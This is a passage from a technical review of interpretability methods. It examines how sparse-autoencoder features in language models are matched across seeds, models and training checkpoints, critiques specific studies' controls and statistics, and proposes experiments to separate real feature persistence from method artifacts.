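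The overlap also needs a ceiling, which one could estimate by fitting the adapters for a single model twice, from different seeds, and comparing the latents that each version activates on the same text. If the index were 0.62, the overlap between two different models would be almost as high as the overlap between two fits of the same model. If it were 0.95, many of the active latents would be specific to each model.

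Even with both references, the overlap would mostly measure how well the adapters align the models, because training pulls the representations of the same text together and a dictionary gives similar outputs for similar inputs. However, the alignment works on new text and the part fitted to each model is linear, so these models must carry much of the same information. When Kim and colleagues fitted linear maps directly between Llama's activations and those of the other four models, the maps explained only 35–44% of the variance. They still picked the right text out of 4,096 about 99% of the time, so finding the matching text requires much less agreement than having the same features.

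The adapters can also discard information specific to one model before it reaches the dictionary. Kim and colleagues fitted OLMo's adapters partly to match the average representation of the four source models, and mapping OLMo's activations into the shared space and back preserved only 73% of their variance. Replacing the five models' activations with the shared dictionary's reconstructions raised next-token loss by 0.19–0.40 nats, compared with 0.06–0.13 for dictionaries trained on each model separately. The adapters could therefore remove a feature that only OLMo has without lowering the overlap.

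The overlap of 0.6 applies only to models that were easy to align. Kim and colleagues screened nine candidates with the linear maps to Llama and rejected five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, because the maps found the right text less than 5% of the time. The rejected models may still have many of the same features, since a linear map can fail for other reasons.

Individual latents also vary in consistency. For 590 latents, Kim and colleagues compared the inputs that most strongly activated each one in different models and found a median overlap of 0.569. The two published examples, latents for cardinal numbers and nationalities, had overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82 because Kim and colleagues chose them from the most consistent group. A latent's own overlap is therefore the figure to check before reusing its label in another model.

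### Interpretable latents in random transformers

Two models can also agree because they process the same text, regardless of what they have learned from it. Heap et al. trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The gap was wider in small models.

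The scores fell to near chance when Heap et al. gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This suggests that the interpretable latents in random networks depend on each token having the same vector every time it appears. A random network gives similar activations each time it processes the word "lion", so an SAE can learn a "lion" latent even though the network has learned nothing. In the random models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer, while in the trained models they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers.

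Two random networks with different seeds could both produce a "lion" latent that fires on the same tokens, and a study that matches latents by firing pattern would count the pair as a universal feature. As a related control, Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries for a trained and a randomised Pythia-70m. They found very little similarity, and only about 1% of pairs passed their filters. They conclude that their method detects what models compute and not just patterns in the text. The control supports this less strongly than it seems to, because it used the SAEs trained on 100 million tokens, and with those only 2–4% of pairs typically passed even between trained models. It also compared a trained model with a random one, whereas comparing two random models would show how much agreement arises without any learning.

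Features that cover many different words, such as the one for medical text, are harder to explain this way. Testing them still requires the control, because attention in a random transformer also mixes information from nearby words.

### Recurrence and survival

If a feature recurs across many seeds but not in random networks, the most likely explanation is that the data and training objective favour it. Researchers can then expect to find it in the next model trained in a similar way. How similar the training must be is an open question, since Gurnee and colleagues deliberately kept the architecture and data the same. Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence, as it is with retrained dictionaries.

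If a company replaces its model with one trained from scratch, and a new latent fires on almost the same texts as the old "deception" latent, the company can say that the new model also distinguishes those texts, but not that the feature survived, because the new model inherited nothing from the old one. It also can't reuse the old direction. McCann took steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour) from one Pythia model and added them unchanged to others, where they disturbed the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model.

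*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons, meaning those that match neurons in the other models, were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them noticeably worsened the models' predictions. But a neuron could stay universal while changing what it represents, for example by matching comma neurons in the other models at one checkpoint and medical neurons at the next. To find out whether it still represents the same feature, researchers have to compare it with its own earlier firing pattern.

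## Matching separately trained dictionaries across checkpoints

To compare a feature with its earlier version, researchers have to find it in the dictionary trained on an earlier checkpoint, where it will have a different index and may not appear at all. Stecher and colleagues tried this across all of pretraining for two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

### Building lineages

They took seven checkpoints of each model, at steps 0 (before any training), 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). They trained a new TopK SAE at four layers of every checkpoint, with k = 32 and, for the smaller model, 49,152 latents. They counted a latent as active if it fired on at least 0.5% of a fixed sample of 20,000 tokens. Usually only about 800 latents per layer met this threshold, so the study covers frequent latents and leaves out most of each dictionary.

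For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, Stecher and colleagues correlated the latents' firing patterns, found the best one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, and kept the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Chaining these pairs gives a lineage, a sequence of latents that supposedly represent one feature. A lineage starts with a latent that has no match at the previous checkpoint (a birth) and ends with one that has no match at the next (a death). They call this record the feature's life history.

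Few lineages lasted across most checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, 51 lineages covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, including 37 that covered all six. In Pythia-410M, 49 covered at least four. Most of these persistent latents were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

Latents with high firing entropy, meaning those that fire broadly, survived far more often. In the smaller model, 43% of the top quarter of latents by entropy at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

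These are the latents whose firing patterns settled early while their directions kept changing, a contrast that selecting them by firing only partly explains.

### Removing the persistent latents

Stecher and colleagues then removed all the persistent latents from all four layers at once and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of roots that had not persisted, and of leaves. A root is a latent whose firing pattern contains those of at least ten others, and a leaf is one whose firing pattern contains no other latent's. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

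| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent latents | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 nats means the model's probability for the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.5. Stecher and colleagues report a 91-fold gap between persistent latents and leaves in the smaller model, but one of the two increases is indistinguishable from zero, so the ratio means little. In the larger model, the ratio is about 2. The increase there is also larger for leaves than for non-persistent roots, so a latent's place in the hierarchy does not reliably indicate its importance.

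The difference between persistent and non-persistent roots is clearer in the larger model, since the intervals overlap in the smaller one. Stecher and colleagues matched the leaves to the persistent latents by firing rate but describe no such matching for the non-persistent roots, so the persistent latents may have a larger effect partly because they fire more often.

Of the 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M, 19 were hard to interpret, firing on things like the symbol that replaces unreadable characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, as much as removing all 51. Removing the other 32, which include latents for word endings and for connectives such as "however", raised it by 0.001 nats. Persistence alone therefore does not make a latent important. The interval for the 19 runs from 0.06 to 2.55 nats, which suggests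 that a few of the 32 test passages account for much of the increase.

In another test, Stecher and colleagues gave each persistent latent in the final dictionary the decoder direction it had at step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the latents did. They infer that most of training adjusts the directions of latents whose firing patterns are already fixed. But the old directions would fail just as badly if the model's coordinates had only rotated since step 1,000. Fitting a rotation between the two checkpoints before swapping the directions would help distinguish these explanations.

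### Errors accumulate along a chain

A feature's lineage stays unbroken only if the matcher finds the feature at every transition. Suppose a model does not change at all, and the matcher finds 90% of the true pairs at each transition, missing the rest because the new dictionary lacks the latent or because the correlation falls just short of the cutoff. After six transitions, only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the features still have unbroken lineages. The others seem to have died, and any that the matcher finds again later also count as births.

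| True pairs found at each transition | Unbroken after five | Unbroken after six |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 94% |
| 95% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 59% | 53% |
| 75% | 24% | 18% |
| 42% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The table is based on the assumption that every feature is equally likely to match. If half the features always match and the other half match 80% of the time, the average match rate is still 90%, but 63% of features survive six transitions because the misses are concentrated in the same half. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues had this uneven pattern.

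Taking checkpoints more often makes neighbouring models more similar, but it does not necessarily help, because each new dictionary is another chance to lose a feature. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the output weights of Pythia-160M develop, includes a baseline with 32 separately trained SAEs, one per snapshot. If that many dictionaries were matched in sequence and each step missed 2% of true pairs, 47% of unchanged features could not be traced from the first snapshot to the last.

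By the same arithmetic, the reported survival of 43% over the five transitions from step 1,000 to the end corresponds to a match rate of 84% per transition, and the reported 0.6% corresponds to 36%. A slightly more than twofold difference in match rate therefore produces a 72-fold difference in survival.

Such differences can arise even when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with nine different seeds on a fixed Pythia-160M. The latents that fired most often tended to reappear with all eight other seeds and the rarest ones with none, though there were many exceptions. Broad latents may therefore survive better in Stecher and colleagues' data because SAE training recovers them more reliably, whether or not they also last longer in the model.

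The total number of deaths is also hard to interpret. If only 37 of the 3,198 latents active at step 1,000 have unbroken lineages, the average match rate is about 41% per transition. Paulo and Belrose found a similar rate, 42%, between two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. The comparison is rough because they matched latents by weights instead of firing patterns, used a feed-forward layer and included rare latents.

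The figure of 37 also seems inconsistent with the survival rates, because 43% of the top quarter would be about 340 latents. According to a caption in the paper, latents in the persistent group had to meet further conditions, such as being a root, which might explain the difference.

Stecher and colleagues' SAEs would probably differ substantially between seeds even on the same checkpoint, because each was trained on at most about 256,000 activations. Lim and colleagues, who also worked with a Pythia model, used about 200 times as many activations in their shortest runs and still found few stable latents.

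TopK selection may add more noise, because whether a latent fires depends on its competitors as well as on its own score. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) switched off single latents in public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. In 74–89% of cases, this changed which latents the SAE at the next layer selected. Small differences between checkpoints could likewise push a latent below the cutoff on many tokens, even if its own score hardly changes.

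Births per training step can appear to fall just because checkpoints get further apart. Stecher and colleagues report a fall of about 40-fold in the first 1% of training, but their checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at the start and up to 40,000 apart later, so a constant number of false births per transition would also produce a 40-fold fall in the rate. However, their births per transition fall too, which retraining noise of constant size would not produce. Measured by the tokens on which new latents fire, births in the smaller model drop from 1.29 million in the first transition to 154,000 in the second, and then to about 23,000 per transition.

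### Measuring the floor with an unchanged model

Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more independent initialisations for the smaller model and two more for the larger. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%. In every run, at least 70% of the persistent latents had fired broadly from when they first appeared. In the larger model, removing persistent latents again hurt performance more than removing other roots.

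The summary statistics are therefore repeatable, but two runs could each find 51 persistent latents and have none in common. The paper doesn't report a match rate for two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, so the seed floor is unknown.

A more direct control would be to train six SAEs with different seeds on the final checkpoint, treat them as if they came from six successive checkpoints, and build lineages by the same rule. Every birth and death would then be an error, and the survival rates would show how much of the 43% and the 0.6% comes from the method.

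This control would probably reproduce some of the other findings too. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from GPT-2 and found that those that reappeared across seeds affected its predictions much more than those that did not. Lineages built from a single checkpoint should therefore also contain a persistent group of latents that affects predictions more than the rest.

The same may be true of Stecher and colleagues' predictor, which uses six properties of a latent at step 1,000, mainly how broadly it fires. Given one latent that will persist and one that won't, it ranks the persistent one higher 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger. Lim and colleagues' classifier, which predicted only whether a latent would reappear with a new seed, scored 87%.

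In both Pythia models, however, the cosine similarity to the final direction rose gradually from one dictionary to the next, which we would not expect if the model were not changing.

Researchers can also measure changes between checkpoints without matching dictionaries. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active SAE latents in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39. Stecher and colleagues found that the effective rank of the activations themselves, roughly the number of dimensions in use, had also dropped from 84 to 28, and it later reached 13. An SAE trained on ten times as much data still had only 38 active latents, so short SAE training did not cause the drop.

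However, replacing this layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions hurt the model's predictions more than using the average activation did, so the dictionary no longer described the layer usefully. Meanwhile, the model's loss kept falling. We therefore can't conclude that hundreds of features left the model.

### Neighbouring matches do not guarantee distant ones

Latents can drift along a chain of matches, as communities can, even if the matcher never misses a pair, because similarity above a cutoff is not transitive. Suppose a latent's direction is at 0 degrees at one checkpoint, 40 degrees at the next and 80 degrees at the one after. Each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.77, which passes a cutoff of 0.7. The first and last have a cosine of only 0.17, so comparing them directly would find no match.

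If two successive matches each have similarity s, the similarity between the first and last features can be as low as 2s² − 1. The same formula applies to firing patterns, since a correlation is the cosine between two patterns after subtracting their means. At Stecher and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5, the lower limit is −0.5, so two accepted matches don't guarantee even a positive correlation between the first and last features. Guaranteeing a correlation of 0.5 across five matches would require about 0.98 at each one.

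This is the worst case, where every change is in the same direction. If the changes are unrelated, the similarities roughly multiply, so five links with a similarity of 0.77 each give a similarity of about 0.27 between the first and last checkpoints.

Stecher and colleagues directly compared the persistent latents' earlier firing patterns with their final ones. The average correlation was already high at step 1,000, so drift is not a serious objection to the persistent group as a whole. They report no such check for the other lineages used to calculate the survival rates.

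Another safeguard is to match all the checkpoints together and require cycle consistency, which means that following the matches from checkpoint A to B to C and back to A always leads to the starting latent. *Cycle-Consistent Multi-Graph Matching for Self-Supervised Annotation of C.Elegans* (2025), which matches cell nuclei across many worms, notes that enforcing this for every group of three is enough. Seven checkpoints have 35 such groups.

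In the example above, the method must either match the directions at 0 and 80 degrees despite their low similarity or break one of the links between neighbours. Cycle consistency rules out contradictory matches, but researchers still have to decide how much a feature can change and still count as the same feature.

### One fixed SAE or many independent ones

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and fitted an SAE with 960 latents to each of its 12 layers at many checkpoints. They then chose a reference layer and epoch and used two scores to compare each of its latents directly with every other layer and checkpoint, rather than through a chain of matches.

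For the fixed-SAE score, Järve and colleagues apply the reference SAE to activations from the other checkpoint and use Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the latent still ranks the same test images in roughly the same order. This score does not depend on finding the latent again in a new dictionary. But it can be low when the feature is still there and its direction has moved, as in the rotated model whose old latent stopped activating. *Learning to Read Out* reports a similar failure in the output weights of Pythia-160M, where an SAE trained on the final snapshot could not reconstruct early ones.

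The independent-SAE score is the highest rank correlation between the reference latent and any latent in the dictionary trained at the other checkpoint. It can detect a feature that has rotated, but it will be low if the other dictionary did not learn the feature or divided it among several latents. Because each reference latent is matched separately, two of them can have the same best match.

Järve and colleagues keep the higher of the two scores. The table shows what this does in four situations:

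| Situation | Fixed SAE | Independent SAE | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature unchanged, new SAE omits it | high | low | high |
| Feature rotated, new SAE finds it | low | high | high |
| Feature rotated, new SAE omits it | low | low | low |
| Feature gone, a similar one remains | low | may be high | may be high |

Taking the maximum makes false deaths rarer and false survivals more common. Suppose the fixed score misses 30% of surviving features, the independent score misses 40%, and their errors are unrelated. The maximum then misses only 12%. But if each score also wrongly detects 5% of the features that have disappeared, the maximum wrongly detects nearly 10%. Taking the maximum also doesn't solve the problem in the third row, so a low maximum still doesn't prove that a feature has disappeared.

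The maximum also doesn't show which of the two scores produced it. A feature might score a steady 0.8 because the fixed SAE still works at nearby epochs and some latent in a new SAE correlates well at distant ones. That latent could differ from checkpoint to checkpoint. Reporting both scores and the index of the matched latent would show where the evidence for continuity changes.

Another difficulty is that the threshold for presence varies by feature. Järve and colleagues count a feature as present wherever its score exceeds half of its highest score outside the reference point. A feature whose highest score elsewhere is 0.9 is therefore absent at 0.44, while one whose highest is 0.2 is present at 0.11. This is useful for seeing where each feature is strongest, but the resulting lifetimes do not reflect a common standard of similarity. Even a feature that existed only at the reference point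 will count as present in at least one other place if it has a positive score anywhere else.

Järve and colleagues used these scores to study migration, meaning a change in the layer where a feature is easiest to detect. Most of the movement was towards earlier layers, and it was concentrated early in training. The average shift towards earlier layers reached about 2.5 layers at some reference points. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any reference point.

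Retraining noise should shift features in both directions, so it does not readily explain this asymmetry. A systematic difference between the SAEs might explain some of it. The SAEs had higher reconstruction error in deeper layers and later in training. If features become harder to detect there, their apparent centre will move towards the earlier layers. Järve and colleagues say that stronger claims would require experiments with several seeds.

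### Following populations instead of individuals

Some questions about training can be answered without matching individual latents across checkpoints. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (*How LLMs Learn*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,768 latents at each of six checkpoints of a model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They classified a latent as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. They then compared the share of latents in each category across checkpoints.

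At first, most latents were mixed, firing on seemingly random tokens in both English and Japanese. The shares of English and Japanese latents grew by the middle of training. Later the mixed share rose again, but the mixed latents then fired on related meanings in both languages, such as passages that define a term. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learns each language separately before it links them.

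These shares don't depend on how the latents are numbered, so a broken lineage cannot distort them. But they do depend on the dictionary, since a feature that splits into three English latents counts three times. Inaba and colleagues classified the language of every latent automatically, but they judged by hand whether latents represented single tokens or broader concepts, using only 100 latents per checkpoint. A share of 30% in a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

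Comparing populations also doesn't show what happened to any particular feature. A latent for definitions in both English and Japanese at a late checkpoint might have developed from an English one that gradually came to include Japanese, from two separate features that merged, or from neither. All three histories could produce the same shares at every checkpoint.

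## Warm-starting each dictionary from the previous checkpoint

Matching separately trained dictionaries loses some features at every transition, even when the model has not changed. A warm start avoids this loss because each latent keeps its index, so no matching is needed. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied warm starts to pretraining in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, calling the method SAE-Track. But with a warm start, a latent may persist only because each dictionary inherited it from the previous one.

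### How SAE-Track works

Xu and colleagues call this procedure recurrent initialization. They train one SAE from random weights on activations from the model's first checkpoint. They then copy its weights, continue training the copy on activations from the next checkpoint, and repeat this through the end of pretraining.

In the main example, layer 4 of Pythia-410M, the first SAE trains on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The chain of nearly 60 SAEs takes about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE were trained from scratch on 300 million.

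The justification is that a model changes only slightly with each update. Suppose the gradient's length never exceeds G and the learning rate is η. One step of gradient descent then moves the weights by at most ηG. If moving the weights by some distance moves an activation by at most L times that distance, one update changes the activation x by at most

‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG.

An SAE that reconstructs the old activations well should therefore do nearly as well on the new ones, and needs little further training.

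However, the bound covers a single update, and the checkpoints are many updates apart. Xu and colleagues use every saved checkpoint up to step 23,000, most of them 1,000 steps apart, and then checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. Over n updates, the bounds add up to nηLG. If one update can move an activation by 0.1% of its length, 1,000 updates can move it by its whole length, and 5,000 by five times that. The actual movement may be much smaller, since 1,000 such changes in unrelated directions would typically add up to only about 3% of the activation's length. But the theorem does not guarantee this, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real checkpoints lack the ideal continuity it describes.

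Small changes accumulate over a training run, as the failure of the final-snapshot SAE in *Learning to Read Out* showed. With warm-starting, each dictionary only has to adjust to the changes since the previous checkpoint, but neighbouring checkpoints still have to be similar enough for this to work.

### Changes in meaning and direction

Xu and colleagues tracked latents by index and read the text that most strongly activated each one at different checkpoints to see how their meanings develop. They distinguish token-level latents, which fire mainly on one token such as "century", from concept-level latents, which fire on related tokens. For example, a concept-level latent for user authentication fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level latents were present from the first checkpoint, before any training, while concept-level latents emerged gradually.

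In a random sample of 256 latents, some kept their meaning throughout, some shifted from one meaning to another, and others began with noisy activations that gradually grouped around a token or concept.

The researchers labelled the latents by hand, so the boundaries between these patterns depend on judgement. One latent initially fired on the word "firm" in every sense, including "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, its strongest examples all referred to companies. The latent kept the same number, but that doesn't establish whether the feature survived with a narrower meaning or whether a feature for a kind of organisation replaced one for a word.

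Xu and colleagues also measured how features form without relying on the latent's identity at earlier checkpoints. For each latent in the final SAE, they took the tokens that activated it most, typically 25, and went back to the model's own activations on those tokens. Their progress measure is

Mᵢ(t) = average similarity among these activations at step t − average similarity among activations on random tokens.

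The measure was usually high from the start for token-level latents and rose gradually for concept-level ones. It is better evidence about the model than a latent's label, because the activations at step t do not depend on any SAE. But some of the rise comes from using the final SAE to select the tokens, since it picks tokens that the final model treats alike. Selecting the tokens at an early checkpoint and following them forward would also reveal groups that the model treated alike at first but not later.

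Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction during training with its final direction. The cosine similarities varied widely at first and approached 1 late in training. Many directions kept changing after the latent's meaning had settled. The same pattern appeared in other Pythia and GPT-2 models.

Warm-starting cannot easily explain this drift, because it makes successive directions more alike. Stecher and colleagues, who trained every SAE independently, also found that firing patterns settled before directions. The late convergence is less informative. An SAE that starts from its predecessor's directions and trains only briefly on similar activations should show high cosines even if a fresh SAE would not have found those directions.

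Some of the drift could also come from the SAE itself, because it keeps training throughout the chain. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, directions must have kept moving long after the first 50 million tokens, even though the model was fixed.

### Two checks on the method

Xu and colleagues made two further comparisons to test whether their results were artifacts of SAE-Track. In one, they trained an ordinary SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint and compared it with the last SAE in the chain. The two had similar reconstruction error, explained variance and sparsity, and the warm-started SAE reached these values much sooner.

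This shows that the chain ends with a good SAE, but not that it ends with the same latents. Paulo and Belrose found that a new seed alone can change most of a dictionary. Since Xu and colleagues had already trained the fresh SAE, they could have matched its latents to the chain's with little extra work, which would have been a much stronger test.

The other comparison reversed the chain, starting from the final SAE and training it on earlier and earlier checkpoints. In the original order, the first SAEs might fill the dictionary with simple features and leave no room for complex ones. The reverse chain showed the same overall development of features and directions, so the order of the checkpoints does not seem to cause that pattern.

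Reverse tracking also makes it less likely that the drift comes from the SAE still settling. An SAE that is still settling should change most near the start of its chain, at early checkpoints when the chain runs forwards and at late ones when it runs backwards. If the directions change at the same checkpoints in both runs, the model is the more likely cause.

The reverse chain does not address inheritance, because each of its SAEs also starts from its neighbour. A round trip would test more. If latent 512 fires on French at step 10,000 in the forward chain, one could continue the chain to the end of training and back to step 10,000, then check whether the latent still fires on the same tokens. If it doesn't, its meaning at that checkpoint depends on the sequence of checkpoints the SAE was trained on.

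Xu and colleagues acknowledge that latents often cannot be followed reliably from the beginning because, among other reasons, features merge and SAEs tend to differ between runs. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations also pointed the same way during an early phase. The average cosine between random tokens approached 1, so the progress measure could barely detect any progress, and tracking became unstable around that point. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop, not for enforcing strict tracking.

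### Dictionaries that start out the same

A dispute about a different kind of SAE shows most clearly what inheritance can do to a measure of agreement. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, wanted dictionaries that agree across seeds. They required every decoder direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations:

D = WC + Λ.

The rows of D are the decoder directions. The rows of C are fixed reference points, which are the centres of the groups k-means finds in the activations. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ allows a small deviation. Tying the directions to the data is meant to keep them from drifting differently in each run.

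On DINOv2, a vision model, archetypal dictionaries from four runs matched each other much more closely than ordinary TopK dictionaries did, with an average matched cosine of 0.927 compared with 0.542. The two types of dictionary explained almost the same share of the variance.

Brzozowski and Chung objected in 2026 that the runs had all started from the same dictionary. The published code sets W to the identity matrix, so each latent's starting direction is one of the reference points, which are the same in every run. The encoder weights and the order of the data varied, but the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training began. The ordinary TopK dictionaries had started from different random directions.

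Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. Suppose one pair of dictionaries starts at a distance of 0 and ends at 0.07, and another starts at 0.88 and ends at 0.17. The first pair is more alike at the end, but training has moved its dictionaries apart. Only the second pair is evidence that the data lead different runs to the same directions.

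They therefore gave archetypal dictionaries random starts and tracked the distance between two training runs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. This distance is the average, over all directions in one dictionary, of 1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest direction in the other. The distance started near 0.88 and fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK dictionaries, it fell to about 0.17. With the shared start, it stayed at zero.

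They also gave ordinary TopK dictionaries the archetypal starting directions. The table shows end-of-training distances from a separate set of runs. These distances are based on one-to-one matching, so they are not comparable with the 0.35 and 0.17.

| Dictionary | Starting directions | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
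| Ordinary TopK | shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary dictionaries with only the shared start agreed better than archetypal ones, which is strong evidence that the starting directions, not the constraint, produced the agreement in these settings. In the language model, the archetypal constraint also lowered the explained variance from 0.914 to 0.758.

The claim that the constraint slows convergence is less secure. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and images of rabbits from one vision dataset, and they didn't try other hyperparameters. They also note that longer training could change the ranking. Random weights may also be a poor start for an archetypal dictionary, because averaging many reference points at random gives directions near the centre of the data. *Aligned Training* (2026) repeats the criticism but comes from the same two researchers, so it adds no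 independent support.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They also reported a benefit that does not depend on agreement between runs. In one vision model, the latents closest to a classifier's class directions had an average similarity to them of 0.50 with archetypal dictionaries and 0.29 with ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has such advantages. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) still cited the archetypal method as an improvement in consistency.

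Choi and colleagues also provide evidence for why independent starts matter. They generated artificial activations from known directions, in 16 settings of varying difficulty, and trained several kinds of dictionary on each from three seeds. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Part of this correlation is probably due to easy settings improving both, but it is still a reason to trust agreement between independent runs. With a shared start, agreement is no longer good evidence of recovery, because two identical random dictionaries agree perfectly without having recovered any of the true directions.

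SAEs in a public collection can also share a starting point that users may not know about. Another group had used SAEs from Gemma Scope to match latents one-to-one between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the successful matches probably depended on the shared seed.

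A warm start can save time without determining the result. In an experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a dictionary-learning algorithm took 5 rounds or fewer to score 0.94 at recovering the true latent values when it started from a trained SAE's directions, and about 50 rounds when it started from random ones. The true values were known, so both runs could be checked against them. SAE-Track has no known answer to check against, and nobody has shown that its chain would end with the same latents after a different start.

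The clock-face dictionaries show how initialization can determine the result. Whether a chain begins with latents at 3, 7 and 11 o'clock or at 1, 5 and 9, nothing pushes them away from those positions. Either chain would show three latents persisting through all of training, although only the plane they lie in is a property of the model.

### Cosines measured from the wrong origin

Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, with cosine similarity itself. Language model activations usually have a mean some distance from zero, so vectors that include it point in roughly the same direction, however much they differ from one another.

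The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

The k-means reference points for Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.362 with one another. Centring the activations first, by subtracting their mean, reduced this to 0.002. For DINOv2, centring reduced the average from 0.298 to about zero. Archetypal directions are prone to this similarity because they are averages of activations and so contain the mean. An ordinary SAE can put the mean in its decoder bias, so its directions can represent differences from the mean.

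Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the activations, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in the experiments above, so the case against the shared start does not depend on this discrepancy.

In a warm-started chain, a latent could seem to keep its direction when only the mean shared by the dictionary's latents has stayed the same. A researcher can check for this by averaging the cosine similarity between different latents in the same dictionary. If the average is well above zero, a high cosine between checkpoints is partly due to what the latents have in common, so it is weaker evidence that an individual latent kept its direction.

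### How a number outlives its meaning

The same latent index can also come to represent a different feature. Latents sometimes stop firing during SAE training, and many training programs reuse them. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) uses a method based on the work of Bricken and colleagues. Every 500 steps, the program restarts any latent that has not fired for 1,000 steps, using the inputs with the highest reconstruction error.

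Suppose a warm-started chain uses this recipe, and latent 512 fires on French text until step 40,000, then stops firing. The program restarts it on computer code that the SAE had been reconstructing badly. At step 45,000, latent 512 is active and easy to interpret, but it now represents an unrelated feature. Someone who follows it by number would wrongly report that a French feature had turned into a code feature. Researchers should therefore start a new history for a latent whenever it is restarted, even though its number stays the same.

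Xu and colleagues exclude latents that never or rarely fire, so their three patterns cover only latents that remain in use, with no category for features that disappear. With a fixed set of numbered latents, a feature can drop out of the results without being counted as a death.

Gradual replacement is harder to notice because the feature never stops firing. Drift accumulates along a warm-started chain just as it does along a chain of matches, and this chain has more than 50 transitions. Even if firing patterns had a correlation of 0.98 across each transition, the correlation between the first and last patterns would be only about 0.32 if the changes were unrelated.

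A latent's firing pattern can change even when its direction stays fixed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs. For example, suppose a dictionary has latents pointing east, north and north-east. The activation (1, 1) can be described as one unit east plus one unit north, or as about 1.41 units north-east. If the encoder switches from the first description to the second during training, the east and north latents stop firing on this input, even though the dictionary's directions have not moved and the model may not have changed.

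### Controls for a warm-started chain

Experiments that need few resources compared with the original study would reveal most of these problems. Each row of the table gives a result that would be evidence against treating a persistent number as a persistent feature.

| Control | Result that would be a warning |
|---|---|
| Match the chain's last SAE to a fresh one | Fewer matches than between two fresh SAEs |
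| Run a second chain from another seed | Latents persist within each chain but differ between chains |
| Continue the chain on one unchanged checkpoint | Directions drift as much as they do between real checkpoints |
| Remove a feature from the activations and continue the chain | The latent goes on firing as before |
| Compare the first and last firing patterns directly | Low correlation despite high correlations at every step |
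| Log every silence and restart | The number continues across a gap |

The first control needs at least two fresh SAEs to measure the seed floor. If two fresh SAEs for the final checkpoint share 75% of their latents and the chain's last SAE shares 74% with each of them, inheritance has made little difference to the final dictionary. If the chain's last SAE shares only 40% with each, many of its latents are there because of the chain's history, and their persistence across checkpoints is weak evidence about the model.

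The second control can also identify which individual latents to trust. If one chain has a latent that fires on French text throughout, and a chain with a different start has a latent with the same firing pattern throughout, neither chain could have inherited it from the other. In SAE-Track's main example, a second chain would require another 1.1 billion tokens, fewer than training four SAEs from scratch would.

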